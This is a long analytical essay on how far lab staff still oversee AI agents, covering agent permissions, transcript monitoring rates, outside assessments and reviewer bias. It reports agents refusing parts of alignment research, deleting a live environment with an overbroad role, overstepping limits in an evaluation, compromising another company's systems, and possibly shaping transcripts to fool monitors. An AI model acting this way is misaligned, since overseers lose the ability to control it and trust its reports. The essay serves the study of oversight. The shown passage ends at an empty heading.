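A lab could get at least 80% of the benefit of agents from no more than 20% of the access, according to a guess in one reply. Those numbers aren't based on measurement, but the idea is plausible. Human developers would also deliver features faster if each had full control of the live servers and the customer database, but most companies don't allow it. An agent may also need broad access less than a person does, because it can quickly learn the background to an unfamiliar task from documents and won't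 resign over narrow, repetitive work.

The weak point of this reply is that separation of duties depends on the people being different from one another. Two employees with different jobs would struggle to agree on a plan to steal from their employer, but two agents that run on the same model may share a fault without having to agree on anything. A company can also dismiss one careless developer and keep the rest of its team, whereas anything a lab does about a fault in a shared model affects every agent that runs on it. Assigning repairs to one copy and logs to another does limit accidents, because each has separate credentials, but it doesn't really separate the duties.

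### What agents build at the labs today

In Google's accounts, agents propose changes to core parts of the infrastructure, and the company decides whether to install them. AlphaEvolve found a better scheduling rule for Borg without needing control of it. The rule is code that people can read, which Google DeepMind lists among its advantages because it makes the rule easier to interpret, predict and debug. When AlphaEvolve proposed a simpler circuit for one of Google's AI chips, the design had to pass checks that it still computed the same results.

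A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core component of the company's infrastructure. The system had found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, in two days instead of months, and had reduced unnecessary writes in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said one of its circuits was so counterintuitive, yet efficient, that it went straight into the next generation of chips. Tests can show that such a circuit gives the right answers, but the engineers who approve it rely more on the tests and less on their own understanding than they did with a readable scheduling rule. Nobody can patch the circuit once the chip is made.

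Shlegeris's distinction between users and builders therefore needs refining, because a lab can let agents write critical code while its staff keep the power to install it. This preserves real authority only if the person who installs the code understands what it does. Otherwise she is in the same position as the code owner in the export example, with much more at stake.

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI let agents run the infrastructure as well as use it. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025, and within five months agents had produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged changes. The agents also wrote the tests, the release tools and the scripts that manage the repository. People may review changes but don't have to, and agents often merge their own work.

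The team uses software to automatically enforce rules about the program's structure, such as which parts may depend on which. People chose these rules, but agents wrote the software that enforces them, so in this one product agents already build part of the system that limits agents.

Lopopolo justifies the light checks by arguing that when agents produce far more than people can read, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting for review holds up too much work. That is reasonable for a product with a few hundred internal users, where a bad change causes a few hours of inconvenience. It would be a poor argument for an access system, where a mistake could do lasting damage before anyone noticed it. Lopopolo also warns that the team's results depend heavily on how it built this repository, and that others shouldn't expect the same without a similar investment.

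The code agents write today supports Shlegeris's worry about what they will write more than it supports the administrators' confidence. Agents have written release tools at OpenAI and a scheduling rule at Google, and the companies call both successes and plan to build on them. The administrators can point out that none of these accounts describes agents in charge of the system that issues credentials or the one that keeps the transcripts. The companies may be keeping agents out of those roles deliberately, or the accounts may omit such roles because companies rarely publish details of their security.

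It may also reflect what agents can do so far. OpenAI estimates that its agents still fail at more than half of infrastructure-building tasks, so a lab has good reason to keep them away from its access system even if it trusts their motives. That reason will weaken as agents succeed more often.

### A role with too much access

Limiting agents to using infrastructure protects a company only if somebody sets their permissions correctly. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, reportedly failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, citing four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. They said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that it had decided to delete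 and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the newspaper's claim of a second incident entirely false. A spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it differently, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

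The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its statement, Amazon disputes what was to blame but doesn't deny that Kiro made the change. A person could have given the role too much access, and the agent could then have used it.

Amazon is right that an overly broad role is dangerous whoever holds it, but an agent looking for a quick way to finish a task may be more likely than an engineer to use whatever the role allows. An engineer who receives such a role by accident may never discover it, because she has no reason to try deleting a live environment, and if she did consider it, she would probably ask a colleague first. TechRadar's *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers*, an opinion piece by a director at a software consultancy, makes a similar point about agents that have a senior engineer's permissions without the judgment. It adds that Kiro usually needs approval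 from two people before it acts. If so, the mistake in the role probably removed a human check as well as an automatic limit.

None of this required Kiro to build anything that permissions depend on. Amazon's staff had full formal authority to limit the agent but used it badly, with a setting that nobody appears to have questioned until the service went down. Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Peer review is the traditional protection against insiders, and it depends on the company having enough reviewers.

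### Keeping authority outside the model

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to assume that mistakes of this kind will happen. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) proposes treating every model as a possible insider threat, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants companies to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", which means the controls on what a model may access and do must be outside the model. He bases this on a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions.

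Several of his other proposals resemble the administrators' advice. He proposes that no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence people use to judge it. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. These are recommendations, so they don't show how far Microsoft or any AI lab follows them.

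Nadella's principle also covers only where the controls should be, not who should write them. An access system can run on separate machines that no agent can reach and still contain thousands of lines of code that agents wrote. To close this gap, a lab would have to apply the principle to authorship too, so that agents could propose changes to the access system but only people who understood it could install them. That would be practical if the code stayed small and changed slowly, but new hardware and hurried security work both tend to make it grow and change faster.

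Microsoft is already selling something more ambitious. Hayete Gallot, who runs its security business, describes the agents inside companies as "frequently overprivileged", according to Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'*. She proposes expanding a Microsoft product called Project Perception, in which "Guardian Agents" watch other agents around the clock and adjust their permissions as the risk changes. Microsoft presents this as a way to put predictable controls on unpredictable systems, though Nadella warns against ending up with one opaque model watching another. The approach is attractive because no human team could keep revising the permissions of thousands of agents. But an agent that changes other agents' permissions is helping to run the infrastructure, because it controls part of the access system.

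## How much of the agents' work do staff still check?

The agent that repaired the nightly export changed a dozen lines of code and left a transcript of its work. The code owner read the changed lines the next morning, but probably nobody read the transcript. Going by Anthropic's published figures, its safety staff read about one in a million of the transcripts that the company's own agents produce.

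This low rate understates the amount of supervision, because it leaves out the code owner's review and because an auditor can learn a lot from a small, well-chosen sample. AI models at the labs choose most of what staff read, so the value of that reading depends largely on how well the models choose.

### From an agent's action to a person's eyes

A classifier can block a risky command before it takes effect, but it generally blocks only that command, and the agent can still try something else. Labs could make these classifiers intervene more aggressively, but Pistillo and colleagues expect this would slow the work.

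Most of the checking happens after a session ends, when the monitor reads the transcript. At OpenAI, it reportedly does this within 30 minutes. At Anthropic, further automatic steps filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and staff read a small selection of what is left. Whoever reads a flagged transcript has to decide whether it is a false alarm. If it isn't, somebody has to stop the agent and repair the damage.

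In an earlier post about monitoring its customers' conversations, Anthropic said it has a model summarise each conversation and then summarise the summaries. This lets staff notice abuse such as a click farm, even when no single conversation looks harmful. The company also considered it impractical for people to read unflagged conversations, because there are so many. Summaries save a great deal of time, but a reviewer who starts from one depends on the model to have noticed what mattered.

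### One transcript in a million

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them, according to the company's August 2026 risk report. In September, the company added that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues combined these figures to estimate a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Staff therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of all transcripts.

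Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 OpenAI post that the company's monitoring system sent 0.001% to 0.01% of its coding agents' transcripts for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's rate, but the two are hard to compare. OpenAI's figure includes every transcript that reached the review stage, whether or not anyone read it closely. It also dates from before the agents in OpenAI's research organisation began running for more hours than the humans there worked.

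No company could solve this by hiring more staff. If reading a transcript takes half an hour, Anthropic's 50 a week would take one person 25 hours. Reading every flagged transcript would take 1,250 full-time staff, and reading all transcripts would take at least 625,000.

The monitors don't cover everything either. Anthropic's flag rate applies only to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says its monitoring covers most of the settings where it runs its frontier models. OpenAI also disclosed that agents sometimes ran with monitoring disabled.

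Even a complete record helps only if somebody reads it. In April 2026, a Claude model overstepped its limits during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic didn't notice for about three months. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office, the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office complained that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic widened its monitoring in August.

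A flag can also be lost before anyone sees it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled certain safeguards on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. For eleven months, the setting turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people had this access. The case involved people chatting with a model rather than agents at work, but it shows that a low number of flags may mean either that little went wrong or that the system recorded nothing.

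### The reviews that these figures leave out

These percentages count only the transcripts that reach people through the monitoring system. They leave out code reviews done before merging, such as the code owner's review of the overnight repair. They also leave out cases where a researcher sees that a chart she asked an agent for looks wrong, or an on-call engineer notices that a job has stopped. These are probably the main human checks on most of the agents' work.

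The labs have published much less about ordinary review. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has sections on informal monitoring during ordinary use, monitoring of proposed code changes, and security monitoring. An April update from Anthropic lists AI-assisted review of code changes among the safeguards that can block an action, so an AI model may help even with ordinary review. None of the leading labs has published how many merged changes a person reads in full, or for how long.

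The indirect evidence is mixed. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR, in its November assessment of Anthropic, found that researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions play a minor part so far. Anthropic similarly estimates that people closely direct most of the work in which agents do large chunks. Someone who directs an agent step by step sees much of what it does, even without opening a transcript.

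But staff also have far more to review. Tom's Hardware reported in June, using Anthropic's figures, that the company's typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. If engineers spend as many hours on review as they used to, each line gets an eighth of the time. Engineers also used to write most of the code they merged, so someone on staff usually understood a change before it was reviewed. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it. In a February document quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic concedes that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

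Staff can also miss things in work they requested themselves. During alignment research at Anthropic, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and the people running them didn't notice until a manual review three days later, according to a news story carried by Webull. Comparing the result with the request would have been enough to catch this, without a monitor to detect sabotage.

Code review and transcript review also catch different faults, so neither can fully replace the other. The code owner sees the agent's code but not the steps that led to it. If the agent tried to open five databases it shouldn't read and then wrote a good fix, she would have no reason to object. A safety reviewer with the transcript would see the five attempts, but might not realise if the fix broke another team's program. The owner may also approve code without judging it for herself, and more reviews wouldn't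 necessarily solve that problem.

### What fifty transcripts can show

Defenders of the present arrangement can reasonably say that the percentages prove very little. Auditors don't read every invoice, and managers have never read most of what their staff write. In sampling, how many items someone reads and how they choose them matter much more than the share of the total.

If staff read 50 randomly chosen transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all transcripts are bad. If they read 50 a week for a year and still find nothing wrong, the limit falls to about 0.12%. Both limits are practically the same whether the company has a hundred thousand transcripts or a hundred million.

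But 0.12% of 50 million transcripts is still about 58,000 a week. Random reading can show that a fault is uncommon, which is enough for sloppy code but not for a fault that could do serious damage the first time it occurs, so labs use monitors and filters to select what staff read.

The number of real cases among the 100,000 weekly flags isn't public, but suppose it is 100. If staff picked 50 flagged transcripts at random, each would have a 99.9% chance of being a false alarm, and the chance that all 50 were false alarms would be 0.999^50, or about 95%. Staff would therefore have about a 5% chance of seeing even one real case. A filter that makes real cases more likely to reach staff would raise that chance greatly.

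| Effect of the filter on a real case's chance of reaching staff | Real cases among the 50, on average | Chance that staff see at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower than a false alarm's | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| The same (random choice) | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 times higher | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 times higher | 4.5 | Over 99% |

Staff read the same amount in every row. The rows differ only because of the filter, which is itself an AI. If the filter shares a blind spot with the agents, or an agent has learned to write transcripts that look harmless to the filter, the lab could be in the top row while its staff believe they are in the bottom one. They would read 50 transcripts a week, find only false alarms and feel reassured. Anthropic tests its monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues quote its admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

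Even with the good result in the bottom row, staff see only four or five of the 100 real cases. If all 100 have the same cause, one is enough to start an investigation that finds the rest. But if the week contains a single real case, staff have only a 5% chance of reading it, even with the filter that favours it a hundredfold.

The longer a fault persists, the more likely staff are to find it. With 100 real cases every week, staff who read at random would have an even chance of finding one within 14 weeks, and a 93% chance within a year. Labs now replace their models every few months, so staff might find the fault only after the model had helped to build its successor. The delay would be tolerable if a lab used the same model for years.

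The comparison with managers is less convincing than the one with auditors. A manager can leave most of her staff's work unread because the people who did it know what they did. They can explain it later, complain about it or report a colleague. If nobody reads an agent's work, there may be nobody at the company who has ever known what the agent did.

Reading fifty transcripts a week also leaves staff little capacity to handle a serious incident. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags worth reading, which would take 100 weeks to clear at the usual rate, though they allow that a company could speed up in an emergency. A company surely would speed up. At half an hour each, 5,000 transcripts would occupy 63 people for a week, which a large lab could manage, and flags from one incident would probably resemble each other. Working out what the agents had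 done and whether they were still doing it would be harder.

### What outsiders found

In early 2026, METR, an outside assessor, studied whether agents at four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

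The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because they have to reason through difficult tasks in words. If the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

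METR's reassurance about large rogue deployments therefore depends on somebody already investigating. In an ordinary week nobody is, and reading the 50 transcripts is one of the ways staff would find a reason to start.

In October 2026, METR reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report says about misaligned models in high-stakes settings. METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR had also agreed with the February report's conclusion that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of a small sample of staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's evidence, but other evidence, including its own tests, showed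 that the model couldn't do such research.

A reader of Anthropic's report alone would have had good reason to doubt a conclusion that METR believes is correct. It therefore matters how much outsiders are allowed to see and how much of that they may pass on. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states that they withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

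METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR had spent eleven weeks with the company's data, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. As a result, Infobae reports, the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

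Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. The redacted material included the analysis of what might slow further progress, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the assessment.

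According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have worsened the risks that worry METR. This argument has some merit, especially for training methods. It would be much weaker for the number of transcripts that staff read or the share of planted faults that they catch, since these figures would do little to help a competitor build a better model.

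METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for these assessments, though the companies provide access and free use of their models. It can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing a fee, but it could lose its access, which the companies grant voluntarily.

### Assessors inside the building

Such checks could be more regular if outsiders had a permanent place inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes assessors with roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work. They can use internal systems, interview staff and read documents, usually on site. Regulators already send inspectors into nuclear plants, banks and meat producers.

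METR's three weeks at Anthropic were the first embedded assessment of this kind at a frontier lab. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the lab's agents had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The reviewers couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Like lab staff, they also had more material than they could check themselves, so they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

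Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's has promised to do so on an ongoing basis. Charnock and colleagues want the assessors to examine whether monitors cover the agents' important activity, and whether staff properly escalate and review what the monitors flag. The assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board.

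These terms would have mattered in November, when Anthropic could redact any non-public information it chose. Embedded assessors could also read a random sample of transcripts that no monitor had flagged, which staff with 50 readings a week have little time to do. Even a few assessors could find out this way how much the monitors miss, though they couldn't supervise tens of thousands of agents.

### Testing the reviewers

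Pistillo and colleagues propose a seeded-flaw test to measure directly how much of the agents' work staff still check. A lab or an assessor would plant known flaws in that work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the monitors and the staff. The flaws should be spread across everything the agents do, including work that no monitor covers.

Testing the whole chain is important because the detection rates at each step multiply. Suppose that monitors cover 95% of the agents' work and flag 90% of the faults in it, the filter passes half of those flags on to a person, and the person recognises 80% of the faults she sees. The lab then catches only 34% of the faults. A company that reported only its monitors' 90% would be giving a true figure but leaving out that two thirds of the faults get through.

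American regulators already require tests like this in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports, projects images of fictitious weapons onto live X-ray screens to measure how often its officers notice them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those of real patients or face sanctions, and they aren't told the test samples' known results.

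At AI labs, such tests have so far covered only the automatic monitors. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real transcripts to see what two monitors, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, would miss. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who read what the monitors pass on, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Apollo has an interest in this gap, since it runs such tests itself.

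A lab would find the test harder to run than an airport does. Unlike a picture of a gun on a screen, a backdoor in working code can do harm, so the lab would have to make sure that it never went into service. People, like AI models, behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how well reviewers normally do. The test would also take up much of the reviewers' time. To be 95% confident that less than 1% of faults get through, a lab would need to plant about 300 and catch them all. At their present rate, Anthropic's reviewers would need six weeks to read those 300 transcripts, with no time for anything else.

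Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring the total time it takes for a monitor to flag an agent's action, a person to review the flag, and someone to fix the problem. OpenAI expects staff to dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is new. In a week, 30,000 agents running around the clock would do about five million hours of work.

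If the total time rises sharply, flags are probably arriving faster than people can deal with them, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat this as an alarm. They also want companies to report separately the flags that agents resolve without a person, because a company could shorten the total time by letting agents shut down suspicious jobs on their own. Without that separate figure, a company could report the fastest repairs even though its staff check the least.

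## When staff approve, is the judgment their own?

A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are using their own judgment. If a lab's staff approve 97% of the changes that agents propose, the agents may be doing excellent work that reviewers read closely, or the reviewers may be reading nothing. To learn how much an approval reflects the reviewer's own judgment, someone has to arbitrarily change what the agent recommends and see whether the reviewer's choice changes too.

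Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin did this at Anthropic with professional analysts, in an experiment they published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

### A coin toss behind the advice

Sixty-one analysts took part, all with experience in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what), according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and eleven chose to work without an agent. Each analyst had to judge whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to expand it. This involved four choices of method, each between two options that an expert could defend. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of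 cost.

For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, but the analysts didn't know this. The agents had instructions to argue for their option without distorting the data, and to drop it if the evidence went against it. On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

Pistillo and colleagues cite this result as evidence that formal approval by a person doesn't guarantee a human decision. Analysts would sometimes have chosen the agent's option anyway, so the figure should be compared with a baseline of 50%. Even if every analyst preferred harvest per hectare and ignored the agent, they would agree with it half the time, because a coin toss decided which option the agent favoured. This comparison excludes the eleven analysts who worked alone.

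An agreement rate of 86% means analysts picked an option, on average, 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative. The agent's preference therefore shifted their choices by about 72 percentage points. The table applies the same calculation to the rates that Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives for each choice, assuming the coin landed on each option about equally often.

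| Choice | Analysts who chose the agent's option | Shift due to the agent's preference |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight the data | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare results | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to count | 81% | 62 points |

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Assuming that it disagreed in about half of these cases, they ended up with its option about 77% of the time, compared with 86% overall. Forming an opinion first may therefore give some protection, although the analysts who did so may simply have been more confident.

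Afterwards, more than three quarters of the analysts justified at least one choice with arguments the agent had used, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, but Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. So a lab would learn little by asking its reviewers whether they had made up their own minds.

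People were bad at noticing such influence long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as the students. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the estate agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgment.

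Claude had much less effect on the final recommendation about the farm programme. When it favoured expansion, 54% of the analysts recommended expanding, compared with 36% when it didn't. With only 50 people, the difference could be chance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives the result for the overall recommendation, which also included the option of prolonging the programme. In the main statistical model, an effect at least this large would arise 6.9% of the time if the agents had no influence, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The test was also lenient because it counted only effects in the expected direction.

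When the analysts made this recommendation, they could compare their results with a target, a productivity gain of 3 to 4%. The target probably made them harder to persuade than they were when the choice of method was open. But the results depended on the earlier choices, so the agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly.

The analysts who used agents took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who worked alone. Three of the 50 who used agents made serious errors of method, compared with six of the eleven who worked alone. The analysts who chose to work alone had less experience on average, so the agents may not explain the whole difference. Still, following a competent adviser is often sensible. Nobody made a mistake merely by following the agent's preference, because both options were sound.

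The researchers also made the agents push their options harder than they normally would, and tested only one task. The 86% therefore doesn't measure how often a lab's staff would approve a harmful proposal. A July 2026 study by Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome and two colleagues comes closer, because the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. According to TecnoAndroid, 3,132 people in five experiments answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. Far fewer did so when they had the AI's suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped only slightly. Lab engineers reviewing work in their own field would presumably do better.

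The analysts' experiment shows how an agent's preferences can become a company's decisions without anybody making an error. Labs face many choices between defensible options, such as what counts as a failure in a safety test or which training runs to compare. If most of a lab's agents run on one model, any preference of that model will push all these choices in the same direction. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss knows that she is approving blindly, but the analysts had the data, understood the methods, and in about half of cases believed that the conclusion was mainly theirs.

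### Why reviewers go along

The analysts had a single task to think about, but people who supervise agents for a living usually have many. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the authors did, and 16 used agents several times a week. Interviews with so few people, most of them at one company, can reveal habits but not how common those habits are.

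The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, watched it run and reviewed the finished work. In the overnight repair, somebody had set limits weeks earlier, but nobody planned the work with the agent or watched it, so much depended on the code owner's review at eight. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and they used shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

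The number of requests is part of the explanation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from earlier research that people who keep approving an agent's requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Suppose a reviewer receives 60 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful. She will see a harmful request about once every 17 working days. For all the other requests, reading carefully takes longer than glancing and leads to the same approval.

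The reviewer often wants the work finished too. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person who supervises an agent is usually also its user. The code owner may need the exported table for a meeting at ten. Refusing the repair would delay her today, whereas a mistake in it may not appear for weeks, perhaps in another team's results. People also tend to make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and they don't easily switch to slow analysis mid-task.

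The owner's review also starts from the agent's summary. People are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. If the summary says a renamed column broke the export, the owner will check whether the new code handles the new name, but she is less likely to check whether anything else changed. Some developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, although agents can give misleading accounts of their work.

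Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this problem. The Transmitter also describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it.

Finally, the agent that writes the code often writes its tests as well, and developers in the interviews treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Suppose the other team renamed the column because it now records chip-hours instead of hours. If the agent missed this, its tests won't check for it. The export will run, the row count will match and the tests will pass, but the numbers researchers see in the table will be wrong.

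Independent tests would help a good deal. Suppose agents misunderstand 5% of their tasks. If someone who understands the task writes tests that catch 80% of those mistakes, 1% of all changes are still wrong. If the agents write the tests from the same misunderstanding and catch only 10%, 4.5% are still wrong. In either case, the reviewer sees passing tests on every wrong change that remains.

Anthropic has acknowledged such habits in its own teams. Its admission about poorly understood code changes comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Pistillo and colleagues quote the same card as saying that teams may "rely on model assistance for tasks that affect evaluation integrity". Carelessly approving the program that scores a safety test could lead the company to trust a model that it shouldn't, which is worse than the bad table that results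 from carelessly approving the nightly export.

Careless approvals could also affect the next model directly, since labs use people's judgments in training. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces weak oversight. If tired reviewers approve work because it looks right, a model trained on their approvals may learn to produce work that looks right, whether or not it is. Mitchell and colleagues argue for this effect but don't show it experimentally. Their paper also isn't independent confirmation of the interviews, since it cites the interview study and Samir Passi co-wrote both.

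Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that an overseer needs both the power to intervene and enough understanding to know when to. They worry most about organisations that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The code owner has the opposite problem, because they can intervene but don't understand enough to do it well.

### Is checking easier than doing?

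Staff don't have to be able to do a job to check it. For example, anybody can see in the morning whether the export worked. If most of the agents' work were this easy to check, staff could keep real authority over agents far better at it than they are.

The gap between the effort of producing work and the effort of checking it is widest in mathematics. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take one person at least 3,500 years to read full-time. Nobody needs to read them, because a computer program can check the finished proof step by step. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

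Speed is also easy to check. If an agent claims that a compute kernel runs 23% faster, engineers can time it and compare its results with the old version's. Tests of ordinary code work the same way, as long as someone other than the agent decides what the code should do.

Anthropic's staff used to choose work for agents on this basis. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports on Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they could fully delegate between 0 and 20% of their work, mainly tasks that were boring or easy to verify. A year later, agents led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but labs have probably started to delegate work that is harder to verify.

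In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist describes supervising Claude as he would a graduate student. He chose the kind of problem he gives second-year students, because he knew the answer and could check every step. More advanced students have to choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong. His checking was easy partly because he already understood the problem, and a lab gives up that advantage when it asks agents for something new.

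Alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguished between crisp and fuzzy tasks in his November 2024 essay *Crisp and Fuzzy Tasks*. Roughly, a crisp task has a clear test of success, while a fuzzy task requires somebody to judge whether the result is good. Pistillo and colleagues draw on the essay to warn that human review may become less reliable as agents take on more abstract work.

Design choices are fuzzy. In the overnight repair, the export would work the next morning whether the agent patched it or asked the other team to restore the old column name. The difference might appear a year later, when forty programs each contain their own patch and people are afraid to rename columns. The four choices in the analysts' experiment were fuzzy too, and the analysts could not have settled them with a test.

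Making sure that code has no hidden fault can be harder than writing it. Passing tests doesn't prove that the code has no faults. If a backdoor responds to one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. To rule out a backdoor, a reviewer would have to understand everything the code might do, and rewriting the program herself might be faster.

Research direction is even harder to judge, because a lab sees only the results of the direction it takes. Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned agent with influence over research could favour safety experiments that waste resources, or model designs that people will find harder to monitor. Each proposal might be defensible. The reviewer, like the analysts, would then be choosing between reasonable options while an agent argued for one of them.

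People may not notice even a measurable loss if they have nothing to compare it with. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded on behalf of people. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, participants represented by a weaker model got worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for those with the stronger model. Of 28 people who had used both in different runs, 11 preferred the run with the weaker one. A research manager who is happy with her agents' proposals may likewise not know what better ones would look like.

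The choice of reviewer makes some difference. In its economic research on Claude Code, Anthropic found that people who knew the subject of the work succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors, and that coding skill mattered less. A lab should send the repair to someone who knows what the table is for, even if another engineer is a better programmer. Someone who knows the table would be more likely to notice that the training times had become a thousand times longer.

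### Keeping some decisions for people

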